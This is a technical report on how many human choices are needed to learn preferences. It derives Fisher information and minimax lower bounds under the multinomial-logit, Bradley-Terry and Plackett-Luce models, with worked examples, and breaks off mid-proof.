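# How many human choices are needed to learn preferences: lower bounds under the multinomial-logit model

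## The choice model and what a lower bound says

Preference learning means working out how much people value things from the choices they make. A person picks the best of a few options (products in a shop, say, or two draft answers from a chatbot) or ranks them. A learner, usually a statistical procedure, tries to use many such answers to estimate each option's utility, a number for how much people value it. Researchers ask for choices because people give them more dependably than scores. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) cites psychometric work in which people struggle to put numbers on things but can order them reliably.

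Collecting human answers takes time and money, so it is useful to know how few are enough. An algorithm with a guarantee shows that some number of answers suffices, while a lower bound gives a number below which every possible method fails for at least some utilities. Proving a lower bound requires a precise model of how answers depend on utilities, and most of the theory uses the multinomial-logit (MNL) model.

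### Three models built on one formula

A question is one set $S$ of $K$ options that a person sees together. Option $i$ has utility $u_i$. Under the MNL model the person picks $i$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}}.$$

With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

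$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

The Plackett-Luce model covers rankings. The person picks the top option by MNL, then the next by MNL from those left, and so on, so the probability of a ranking $\sigma$ (with $\sigma(1)$ the best) is a product:

$$P(\sigma \mid S) = \prod_{r=1}^{K} \frac{e^{u_{\sigma(r)}}}{\sum_{s=r}^{K} e^{u_{\sigma(s)}}}.$$

If the person orders only the best $m$ options, the product stops after $m$ factors. A winner-only answer has $m=1$, and a full ranking has $m=K$. Saha and Gopalan (2018) define the answer types this way in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, but they write the model with positive weights $e^{u_i}$ instead of the utilities.

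Suppose three options A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the person chooses A with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. The probability of choosing B over C is 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, so the person gives the full ranking A, B, C with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Even with a whole unit of utility between neighbouring options, the person reports the true order slightly less than half the time.

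If the person sees only A and B, they choose A with probability 0.731. Three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C place A above B, and their probabilities, 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, also add up to 0.731. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that this holds for Plackett-Luce in general, because the probability of an observed order is the same whether one treats the options as the whole set or as part of a larger one.

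### Where the exponentials come from

The formula has a second description, in terms of noisy judgement. Each time a person faces a question, option $i$ gets a momentary utility $U_i = u_i + G_i$, where the $G_i$ are independent random errors, and the person picks whichever option has the highest $U_i$. Models of this kind are random utility models. The choice of noise distribution settles the choice probabilities, and MNL corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for maxima and rare events. Its distribution function and density, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) give in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, are

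$$F(x) = e^{-e^{-x}}, \qquad f(x) = e^{-x}e^{-e^{-x}}.$$

Option $i$ wins if $U_i$ takes some value $x$ and every other $U_j$ falls below $x$. Integrate over $x$ and write $Z = \sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j}$:

$$P(i \mid S) = \int f(x-u_i)\prod_{j \neq i} F(x-u_j)\,dx = \int e^{u_i}e^{-x}\,e^{-Z e^{-x}}\,dx.$$

The exponents of all the distribution functions add up to give $Z$. Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{u_i}e^{-Zt}\,dt = e^{u_i}/Z$, which is the MNL formula. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits Daniel McFadden with proving the converse, that the logit formula implies that the noise has this extreme-value form.

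The same substitution explains rankings. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, define Plackett-Luce as a race in which option $i$ arrives after an exponentially distributed time with mean $e^{-u_i}$. These times are $e^{-U_i}$, so the first option to arrive has the highest noisy utility. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the race among the others then starts afresh, and second place follows the MNL formula over the remaining options. Sorting the noisy utilities from highest to lowest therefore produces a Plackett-Luce ranking, and a winner-only answer is its first entry. Any method that works with winners also works with rankings, because the learner can ignore the rest of the ranking.

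Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the one-unit gaps in the example are smaller than the typical error in a single judgement. Other noise distributions could also describe people's choices. Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's 1927 model for pairs and the probit model for larger sets, but probit choice probabilities have no closed form, which makes the model harder to fit and to prove results about. Some lower bounds, including one by Hajek and colleagues, cover the whole random-utility family.

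### What the answers cannot reveal

Adding 5 to every utility in the example leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because each exponential grows by the factor $e^5$, which cancels. The answers depend only on utility differences, so the learner can learn only those differences, however many questions it asks. Theorists therefore pick one vector from each family of shifted vectors, usually the one whose utilities sum to zero. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*) and Hajek and colleagues both use this convention.

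Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the size of the noise also needs a convention. Bierlaire observes in *Note on the scale parameter* that the data identify only the product of the scale and the coefficients, and that analysts commonly set the scale to 1. Utilities here are therefore in units of noise.

A third limit is that choices reveal little about the size of a large utility difference. If A's utility exceeds B's by 10, B wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. If the difference is 12, B wins about once in 163,000. In both cases, a learner with a thousand answers will very likely see A win every time, and so cannot tell 10 from 12. Theorems therefore assume a bound $B$ on the utilities. Shah and colleagues show that without one, the worst-case error of even the best method is unbounded.

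The ratio of two choice probabilities has a property of its own. From the MNL formula,

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = e^{u_i-u_j}$$

for every set $S$ that contains both options. In the example A is 2.72 times as likely to win as B, whether or not C is on offer. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else the person could have chosen. In Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), Truong, Haupt and Koyejo make it a central theme, both for how much it simplifies and for where it fails. A count shows how much. With ten items and no restriction at all, a table of winner probabilities for every possible set has 4,097 free entries. Under MNL nine utility differences determine them all.

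IIA also lets a learner turn answers about large sets into information about pairs. When the winner is A or B, it is A with probability 0.731, whatever else was in the set. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms rely on this fact. They extract pairwise comparisons from each answer and treat them as independent, a technique called rank breaking. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, called IIA a "sometimes undesirable property", and people do violate it.

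### One utility per item, or shared features

Two different estimation problems use the formulas above, and their lower bounds are not interchangeable.

In one setting, each of the $N$ items has its own free utility. This suits chess players or a fixed catalogue of films. There are $N$ parameters ($N-1$ after the shift convention), and comparing A with B gives no direct information about C. Hajek and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Saha and Gopalan all work in this setting.

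The other describes each option by a vector $\phi_i$ of $d$ known features and makes utility linear in them, $u_i = \theta^\top\phi_i$, with one unknown vector $\theta$ for all options. The number of items can then be very large or infinite, but there are still only $d$ unknowns. The bound $B$ now applies to the length of $\theta$. Each answer gives information about every option that shares the relevant features. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ depends on $\theta^\top(\phi_i-\phi_j)$, so a feature cancels out if its value is the same for all the options within each question, and its weight stays unknown. For this reason, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from a pool of pairwise questions whose difference vectors span all $d$ dimensions. The $N$-item problem is the special case where $d = N$ and each item has a single feature that no other item shares.

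Shared features are the usual setting in the theory of reward learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. Existing models generated $K$ responses to a prompt, and a person ranked them. OpenAI then trained a reward model to assign scores that made the observed rankings probable, and trained the language model further to produce responses with high scores. Learning a separate utility for each response would be useless here, because nearly every response is new. Theorists usually take $\phi$ to be the output of the language model with its last layer removed, and treat it as fixed. This is a simplification, because OpenAI's training could adjust the remaining layers too.

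Choice models are appealing because they convert comparisons into a single number that an optimiser can maximise. With linear utilities, the log-likelihood is also concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe Bradley-Terry as the predominant approach but warn that real data may not follow it.

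Multiclass logistic regression looks nearly identical on the page and is a different problem. It takes one input vector $x$ with $d$ entries and assigns it to one of $K$ fixed classes, each with a separate parameter vector $\theta_k$:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta_k^\top x}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{\theta_l^\top x}}.$$

Since only differences between the classes' parameter vectors matter, this model has $(K-1)d$ free parameters. With $d=20$ and $K=5$, it has 80 unknowns, while the preference problem has 20. Adding a sixth class adds 20 unknowns, but adding a sixth option to a preference question adds none. Economists often combine both kinds of parameter in one model. The Stata manual describes such a model, with one coefficient for each variable that describes the alternatives, such as price, and $K-1$ for each variable that describes the chooser, such as age. A lower bound for multiclass regression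 may grow with $K$ only because there are more parameters to estimate, and it does not carry over to preference questions with a shared $\theta$.

### Minimax risk and the number of questions

Suppose a learner has answers to $T$ questions and produces an estimate $\hat\theta$. Its risk is the expected error when the truth is $\theta$, for instance $E\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$. No method has the smallest risk for every $\theta$ at once, because the rule "always answer zero" is unbeatable when the truth happens to be zero. Theorists therefore judge a method by its worst case and ask how good the best worst case can be. This is the minimax risk:

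$$R_T = \inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta_B} E_\theta\!\left[\ell(\hat\theta,\theta)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ measures error and $\Theta_B$ is the set of parameters that satisfy the bound $B$. The supremum gives each estimator's worst-case error over $\Theta_B$, and the infimum takes the smallest of these over all estimators. In the $N$-item problem, $u$ replaces $\theta$.

A bound on risk becomes a number of questions by rearrangement. Say someone proves that $R_T \ge C/T$ for squared error, where $C$ depends on $d$, $K$ and so on. A learner who wants squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case needs $C/T \le \varepsilon^2$, hence

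$$T \ge C/\varepsilon^2.$$

If $C$ were 30, reaching a squared error of 0.1 would take at least 300 questions, and halving $\varepsilon$ would raise that minimum to 1,200. Some papers instead bound an unsquared error, in the form $C'/\sqrt{T}$, so the required number of questions is $(C'/\varepsilon)^2$. A factor of $1/K$ in an unsquared error therefore becomes a factor of $1/K^2$ in the number of questions.

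The sample complexity is the smallest number of questions with which some method can meet a given target in the worst case. The notation $\Omega(N)$ means "at least a constant times $N$", and $O(N)$ means "at most a constant times $N$". When a lower bound and an algorithm's guarantee agree up to constants, the sample complexity is known up to constants. Many papers set the target in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form, in which the output must be within tolerance $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of questions then need not be fixed in advance, and Saha and Gopalan, like Alovisetti and colleagues, count the expected number asked before the algorithm stops.

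If the options are far apart in quality, a learner may need many fewer answers than a worst-case bound suggests. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* instead gives a bound for each $\theta$. This bound applies only to methods that keep their failure probability below $\delta$ on every instance of the model. Without that condition, a method that guessed the right $\theta$ without using any answers would refute the bound.

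The unit of counting also differs between papers. Here $T$ is the number of questions, whatever their size. Hajek and colleagues count item assignments, which total $TK$ when every set has $K$ options. Larger sets can therefore reduce the number of questions needed while leaving the number of item assignments unchanged.

### Five things a learner might want

The bounds in the literature answer to different goals:

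- Parameter error is the squared distance between the estimated and true utilities, $\|\hat u-u\|^2$, or $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$ with shared features.
- Design-norm error weights each direction by how well the questions cover it. For pairwise questions with difference vectors $z_t$, it is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(z_t^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\big)^2$, the average squared mistake about the utility differences in the questions the learner actually asked. For larger sets Zhu and colleagues average over all pairs in each question.
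- Finding a near-best option means returning one that is almost as good as the best. Saha and Gopalan accept any item that beats the best one with probability above $\frac12-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this allows a utility shortfall of about 0.2.
- Recovering the order means ranking all the items. Alovisetti and colleagues forgive a swapped pair if the two utilities differ by less than $\varepsilon$. (Their $\varepsilon$ is a utility difference, where Saha and Gopalan's is a probability.)
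- The suboptimality gap is the utility lost by acting on the learned preferences instead of the true ones, on average over prompts or other contexts. Zhu and colleagues use it, and so do Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

A learner can succeed at one goal and fail at another. Suppose it estimates the utilities of A, B and C as 4, 1 and 0 when the true values are 2, 1 and 0. The order is correct and the suboptimality gap is zero, yet the squared parameter error, after shifting both vectors to sum to zero, is about 2.7. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which the standard maximum-likelihood estimate does well in design norm, but a system that always takes the option with the highest estimated utility keeps choosing badly however much data it has. This happens because the questions barely covered some of the options,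 and the design norm gives little weight to errors there.

### Who chooses the questions, and when

Shah and colleagues fix the list of pairs before anyone answers. Hajek and colleagues assign the sets in advance, by design or at random, and Zhu and colleagues start from an existing dataset. In adaptive learning, each question may depend on all earlier answers. Saha and Gopalan's learner picks a new set of $K$ items in every round. In the setting of Lee and colleagues, a prompt arrives from an unknown distribution and the learner chooses up to $K$ responses to show. Alovisetti and colleagues present the same full set of items every time, so only the stopping time depends on the answers.

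A fixed list of questions is an adaptive strategy that ignores the answers, so a lower bound that holds for all adaptive learners also holds for fixed lists. A lower bound proved only for fixed lists may not hold for adaptive learners, because a learner looking for the best item can reduce the number of questions by dropping obvious losers early and then asking only about close contenders. Proofs for adaptive learners have to treat the questions as random, because they depend on people's earlier answers.

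## How much one answer reveals: a pair, a winner among K, a full ranking

Lower-bound proofs start from a limit on how much one answer can reveal about the utilities, expressed in terms of Fisher information or KL divergence. Fisher information is a matrix that measures how precisely an answer determines the parameter in each direction. KL divergence measures how easily a learner can distinguish two parameter values from the answers they produce. Under the MNL model, both come from the covariance of the options' features.

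### The information in one choice

With shared features, the log-probability that a person picks option $i$ is

$$\log P(i \mid S) = \theta^\top\phi_i - A(\theta), \qquad A(\theta) = \log\sum_{j \in S} e^{\theta^\top\phi_j}.$$

Write $p_i$ for the choice probabilities at $\theta$, and $\bar\phi = \sum_j p_j\phi_j$ for the average feature vector under those probabilities. The gradient of $A$ is $\bar\phi$, so the gradient of the log-probability is $\phi_i - \bar\phi$. Statisticians call this gradient the score. It is long when the person picks an option with unusual features, and it averages to zero over the possible answers. The Fisher information is its covariance:

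$$I(\theta) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^\top = \sum_{i \in S} p_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top - \bar\phi\bar\phi^\top.$$

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose questions for personalising an image generator. In each question, the user sees $K$ images and picks a favourite.

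For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top I(\theta)\,v$ is the variance of $v^\top\phi$ for the chosen option. If a feature has the same value in every option, the variance in its direction is zero, so its weight stays unknown. Information from independent answers adds up. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, an unbiased estimator's variance in a direction is at least 1 divided by the total information in that direction.

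Expanding the covariance gives a second form, which Hajek and colleagues use for the case of one utility per item:

$$I(\theta) = \sum_{i<j} p_i p_j\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top.$$

Each pair of options adds a term to the information matrix, based on the difference between their feature vectors and weighted by $p_ip_j$. With two options, the Bradley-Terry case, the only term is $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is that difference. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the utilities are equal, and falls to 0.197 when they differ by one unit. So if a person compares two equally good options 400 times, the answers contain 100 units of information about the utility difference, and an unbiased estimate of it has a standard error of at least 0.1.

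The information depends on $\theta$, which the learner does not yet know when choosing the questions. Schacht and colleagues therefore replace each choice probability with $1/K$. They note that for pairs, $\frac12$ is exactly the average choice probability under a Gaussian prior on $\theta$. The replacement still overstates the average information, because $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p=\frac12$ and any spread in $p$ lowers its average.

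### From information to KL divergence

Suppose the true parameter is $\theta$ and a rival hypothesis says it is $\theta'$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two parameters give to the person's answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') = \sum_{i \in S} p_i(\theta)\log\frac{p_i(\theta)}{p_i(\theta')} = A(\theta') - A(\theta) - \bar\phi(\theta)^\top(\theta'-\theta).$$

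The right-hand side is the height of $A$ at $\theta'$ above its tangent at $\theta$. The second derivative of $A$ is the covariance matrix $I$, so Taylor's theorem gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') = \tfrac12\,(\theta'-\theta)^\top I(\tilde\theta)\,(\theta'-\theta)$$

for some $\tilde\theta$ on the line between the two parameters. This is an equality and holds however far apart they are. Lee and colleagues use the same expansion for rankings, applying it to each successive choice.

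Suppose A and B are equally good, but the rival hypothesis puts A's utility 0.2 higher than B's. With the factor of one quarter, the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × ¼ × 0.2² = 0.005 per answer, and the exact value is 0.00499. KL divergence adds up over independent answers, so it takes about 200 answers to reach a total of 1.

If A is instead one of ten equally good options and the person names only the winner, they pick A with probability 0.1 under the truth. The information about A's utility is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and for the same rival hypothesis the formula gives roughly 0.0018. The exact figure is 0.0019, because A's choice probability rises to 0.119 at $\theta'$ and the exact calculation uses the information at a parameter between the truth and $\theta'$. For testing this hypothesis, a ten-way question gives less than half as much information as a direct comparison of A with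 B (own calculations). In exchange, the larger set gives information about nine other items.

### The total in a winner-only answer never exceeds 1

The trace of the information matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the information over all $d$ directions. It measures how much there is to share out among the $d$ unknowns. Lee and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than one, a common convention. Under that assumption, taking the trace of the covariance formula gives

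$$\operatorname{tr} I(\theta) = \sum_{i \in S} p_i\|\phi_i\|^2 - \|\bar\phi\|^2 \;\le\; 1 - \|\bar\phi\|^2 \;\le\; 1.$$

Neither $K$ nor $\theta$ appears in the final bound. The first term is a weighted average of numbers no greater than one, so it never exceeds one, however many options there are.

Two options are enough to reach the limit. If their feature vectors are $v$ and $-v$, each of length one, and their utilities are equal, the person picks each half the time, so $\bar\phi = 0$ and the trace is 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result, since the difference vector is $2v$ and one quarter of $4vv^\top$ is $vv^\top$. So when answers name only the winner, no larger set gives more total information than the best pair (own calculation).

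A larger set can spread the same total information over more directions. Suppose $d=5$ and a question offers ten options with feature vectors $\pm e_1,\dots,\pm e_5$. If all ten have equal utility, one answer gives 1/5 unit of information in every direction. Five such questions give one unit per direction, the same as five pairwise questions, one along each axis.

Opposite feature vectors may not be available. Several answers to the same prompt, for instance, could all have similar features. Larger sets can then help, though only a little. Let $D$ be the greatest distance between the feature vectors of any two options in the set. The pairwise form of the information gives

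$$\operatorname{tr} I(\theta) \le D^2\sum_{i<j}p_ip_j = \frac{D^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big) \le \frac{D^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac1K\Big).$$

A comparison between two equally good options at distance $D$ has a Fisher information matrix with trace $D^2/4$. By this measure, the winner among $K$ options therefore gives at most as much information as $2(1-1/K)$ such comparisons, which is 1.8 for ten options and below 2 for any $K$ (own calculation).

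The trace also limits the KL divergence. The information in any single direction is at most the total, so one winner-only answer satisfies $\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \le \frac12\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$ for a set of any size. Lower-bound proofs use the limit in this form.

### One utility per item

When each item has its own utility, its feature vector has a single 1 in that item's position and zeros elsewhere. The information matrix becomes $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Its diagonal entry for item $i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and its trace is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. The sum of squares is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so the trace is at most

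$$1 - \frac1K,$$

and it reaches this value at equal utilities. For a pair that is one half. For ten items it is 0.9, made up of 0.09 for each item.

A full ranking is a series of MNL choices. Given the earlier picks, the score of each new choice averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish and the information of the successive choices adds up. A choice among $n$ remaining items has trace at most $1-1/n$, and the last item is no choice at all. The total is at most

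$$\sum_{n=1}^{K}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big) = K - H_K, \qquad H_K = 1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K,$$

again with equality when the utilities are equal. $H_K$ is the $K$-th harmonic number, which grows roughly like $\log K$. Hajek and colleagues obtain the same total at equal utilities, as a factor $1-H_K/K$ multiplying a matrix with trace $K$.

The table gives these totals and the equivalent number of pairwise comparisons, counting each comparison as one half. The formula for rankings comes from Hajek and colleagues, and the rest is this report's own calculation.

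| $K$ | Winner-only, $1-1/K$ | Full ranking, $K-H_K$ | Winner-only, in pairwise comparisons | Full ranking, in pairwise comparisons | Pairs in the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 4.41 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 7.07 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 45 |

Showing a person ten items instead of two less than doubles the value of an answer that names only the winner. It multiplies the value of a full ranking by fourteen, because the person makes nine choices instead of one.

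Unequal utilities lower every figure. For options A, B and C with utilities 2, 1 and 0, the trace is 0.49 for a winner-only answer and 0.84 for a full ranking, compared with 0.67 and 1.17 when the utilities are equal. The second choice in the ranking adds 0.39 if A came first, because B and C are left and their utilities differ by one. It adds only 0.21 if B came first, because the choice between A and C is more predictable. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* identifies this dependence on the outcome as a complication in studying rankings. With winner-only answers, the curvature of the log-likelihood is the same whichever option wins.

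Between the two extremes, a top-$m$ ranking stops after $m$ choices, and at equal utilities its total information is $m - (H_K - H_{K-m})$. Naming the best three of ten in order gives 2.66, about 2.96 times as much as naming the winner. The gain is slightly less than $m$-fold because later choices are among fewer items. For a complete ranking of ten it is 7.9-fold. Saha and Gopalan's lower bound for finding a near-best item similarly falls by a factor of $m$.

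### Why 45 pairs are worth 14

In an example from *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), rank breaking turns the ranking b, a, c, d into six pairwise results: b beats a, c and d, a beats c and d, and c beats d. A ranking of $K$ items gives $K(K-1)/2$ such results. Lee and colleagues use this count to argue that rankings should allow faster learning than pairs. Rankings do, but the gain is much smaller than the count suggests. A ranking of ten equally good items gives 45 pairwise results and has a total information of 7.07, while 45 independent comparisons between such items would have 22.5.

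Shared noise explains the gap. A ranking of ten items comes from sorting ten noisy utilities. With Gumbel noise, each noisy utility has Fisher information 1 about its item's true utility, a value that Hajek and colleagues use in a lower bound where an oracle reveals the noisy utilities. The ten together have Fisher information 10. A learner who sees only their order cannot get more than that, so a ranking cannot reach 22.5. Forty-five independent comparisons would involve 90 separate noise draws, two for each comparison, whereas the 45 pairs in a ranking share ten.

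In a ranking of three equally good items, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. A beats both exactly when it comes first, which has probability 1/3, whereas independent results would give 1/4. Once A has beaten B, the chance that it also beats C is therefore 2/3. It is above 1/2 because both comparisons use the same noise draw for A, and a high draw helps A against both. Some results add no information, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C.

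Pairs with no item in common share no noise, so they are independent. Hajek and colleagues use this to split a ranking of $K$ items into $K/2$ separate pairs (for even $K$) and discard the other comparisons. For ten items, this leaves five comparisons with a total information of 2.5. The full ranking has 7.07, so the overlapping pairs do add information.

These figures can be checked against a simulation that Hajek and colleagues also ran. They generated rankings of 1,024 items and split them into rankings of smaller sets, down to pairs, so that every item appeared equally often at each size. When all items had equal utilities, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate was about four times as large with pairs as with complete rankings. The formulas give a factor of 3.97, since each appearance of an item provides information of 0.993 in a ranking of 1,024 and 0.25 in a pair (own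 calculation). When the utilities ranged from −2 to 2, the error was about six times as large with pairs.

A learner who ignores the dependence and treats all 45 pairs as independent still arrives at the right utilities with enough data, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. The cost is in precision. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* derives the large-sample variance of this estimator, which includes a term for exactly the three-item effect above, 1/3 against 1/4. At equal utilities, its formulas reduce to the following information per item from each ranking (own calculation):

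$$\frac{3(K-1)}{4(K+1)}\ \text{ with rank breaking}, \qquad 1-\frac{H_K}{K}\ \text{ with the full likelihood}.$$

For ten items these are 0.61 and 0.71, so rank breaking loses about 13% of the information. The loss approaches 25% as $K$ grows. In the paper's simulations, the standard deviation with rank breaking was only slightly larger, as expected from these numbers.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem. A learner who treats the comparisons as independent credits each item with nine of them, each worth one quarter, for a total of 2.25. That is 3.7 times the actual 0.61, so the reported standard errors are about half their true size.

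Published proofs often use cruder values for the information in a ranking, some too low and others too high. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) uses a lower bound, because it needs to guarantee that an algorithm succeeds. It gives each pair in a ranking a weight of $1/(2K(K-1))$, multiplied by a constant $e^{-4}$. Even without the constant, this makes a ranking of any length worth only one pairwise comparison when each item has its own utility (own calculation). In a ranking of ten equally good items, the true weight per pair is 0.079, which is 31% of the weight of an independent comparison (one quarter).

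Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound and so need a figure that the KL divergence cannot exceed. After the Taylor expansion they drop the subtracted term $\bar\phi\bar\phi^\top$ and replace every choice probability by 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \le \frac K2\sum_{i \in S}\big(\phi_i^\top(\theta'-\theta)\big)^2.$$

The inequality is correct but loose. It amounts to a bound of $K^2$ on the trace of the information matrix. A full ranking consists of $K-1$ choices, each adding at most 1 to the trace, so the trace cannot exceed $K-1$. For ten options, the two limits are 100 and 9 (own calculation).

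### Why more bits do not mean more precision

The trace bound prevents precision from continuing to grow like $\log K$ as options are added. The winner among $K$ options can carry up to $\log_2 K$ bits, which is one bit for a pair and 3.32 bits for ten options. A ten-way question is still not 3.32 times as useful as a pair, because bits measure how unpredictable an answer is, including the part that is pure noise.

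When ten options have equal utilities, the person's answer is as unpredictable as it can be, and all 3.32 bits come from the noise. Precision depends on how much the answer's probabilities change when the utilities change slightly. The score $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ measures that change. If the features have length at most 1, the score has length at most 2, however many options there are.

Suppose one of ten options has a utility 0.2 above the other nine, and the learner has no idea which. The winner's identity has almost 3.32 bits of unpredictability, but the learner gets only 0.003 bits from it about which option is best. If the advantage is 10 units, the best option wins 99.96% of the time and the learner gets nearly all 3.32 bits (own calculations). So a logarithmic gain is possible when the options are far apart and the learner only wants to know which is best. It does not help estimate small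 differences, which is the hard part of measuring utilities precisely.

Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing pairwise choices with numeric scores. They show that the estimation error depends on the number of answers and the number of items in the same way for both, apart from constant factors, even though a choice between two items holds at most one bit and a real-valued score could hold many more. Which format is better then depends on how noisy people's answers are in each.

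## From information to a lower bound: the proof step by step

A guessing game turns the limit on what one answer reveals into a limit on every method. Choose $M$ candidate parameters, any two of them at least $2s$ apart, and suppose that one of them is the truth. A learner estimates it from $T$ answers. If the estimate lies within $s$ of the truth, the true candidate is also the nearest one, so rounding the estimate to the nearest candidate names it correctly. A wrong guess therefore means that the estimate was off by at least $s$. The worst case is at least as bad as the average over the candidates, so for any distance $\rho$,

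$$\sup_\theta E\,\rho(\hat\theta,\theta)^2 \;\ge\; s^2\cdot P(\text{wrong guess}).$$

Moving the candidates farther apart increases the error from a wrong guess, but it also makes the candidates easier for the learner to tell apart. The proof therefore uses the largest spacing at which $T$ answers still leave a substantial chance of a wrong guess. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) describes this reduction from estimation to testing as the usual procedure.

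The proof below is for winner-only answers, $d$ shared features and $T$ questions fixed in advance. It follows the plan that Shah and colleagues use for separate items and that *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) uses for pairs with shared features. The KL bound for general $K$, the packing and the constants are this report's own calculations.

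### What T answers can tell apart

Assume that no feature vector is longer than one. Write $\bar\phi_t$ for the plain average of the $K$ feature vectors in question $t$, and define the design matrix

$$V = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac1K\sum_{i\in S_t}(\phi_i-\bar\phi_t)(\phi_i-\bar\phi_t)^\top .$$

The matrix $V$ is the average Fisher information per question when all options have equal utility. For pairs, it is a quarter of the average of $z_tz_t^\top$. The squared design norm of an error $x$ is $\|x\|_V^2 = x^\top V x$.

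The KL divergence between two parameters is half the squared difference between them, weighted by the information at some point in between. At that point the choice probabilities need not equal $1/K$, but they cannot be much larger if the utilities are small. If every utility lies between $-\frac13$ and $\frac13$, then

$$p_i \le \frac{e^{1/3}}{K e^{-1/3}} = \frac{e^{2/3}}{K} < \frac2K .$$

The variance of any quantity is no larger than its average squared distance from a fixed number. Taking $\bar\phi_t$ as the fixed point, the information at these probabilities is at most twice the information at equal utilities, in every direction. Adding up over the $T$ questions gives

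$$\mathrm{KL}_T(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \;\le\; T\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_V^2 \qquad\text{if } \|\theta\|,\|\theta'\|\le \tfrac13 .$$

Restricting $\theta$ does not weaken the lower bound. The bound concerns the worst case, so the proof can use any candidates that make the problem hard, and candidates with small utilities are enough. The proof does rely on the questions being fixed, because otherwise $V$ would depend on the answers.

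### Two candidates: Le Cam's method

With two candidates, the chance of a wrong guess depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers, meaning the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If each candidate is equally likely to be true, even the best guess is wrong with probability $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. Pinsker's inequality says that $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

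$$\sup_\theta E\,\rho(\hat\theta,\theta)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_T}{2}}\right).$$

In the earlier example, A's utility is either equal to B's or 0.2 higher, and the KL divergence between these two hypotheses is about 0.005 per answer. Over 100 comparisons the divergence adds up to about 0.5, so the total variation distance is at most one half. Any method must therefore guess wrong at least 25% of the time. The best test, which compares the number of A's wins with 52.5, is wrong about 31% of the time.

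Now apply the method to $d$ features. Two candidates at design-norm distance $2s$ have $\mathrm{KL}_T\le 4Ts^2$. Setting $s^2 = 1/(8T)$ makes this one half, and the lower bound on squared design-norm error becomes

$$\frac{1}{32\,T}.$$

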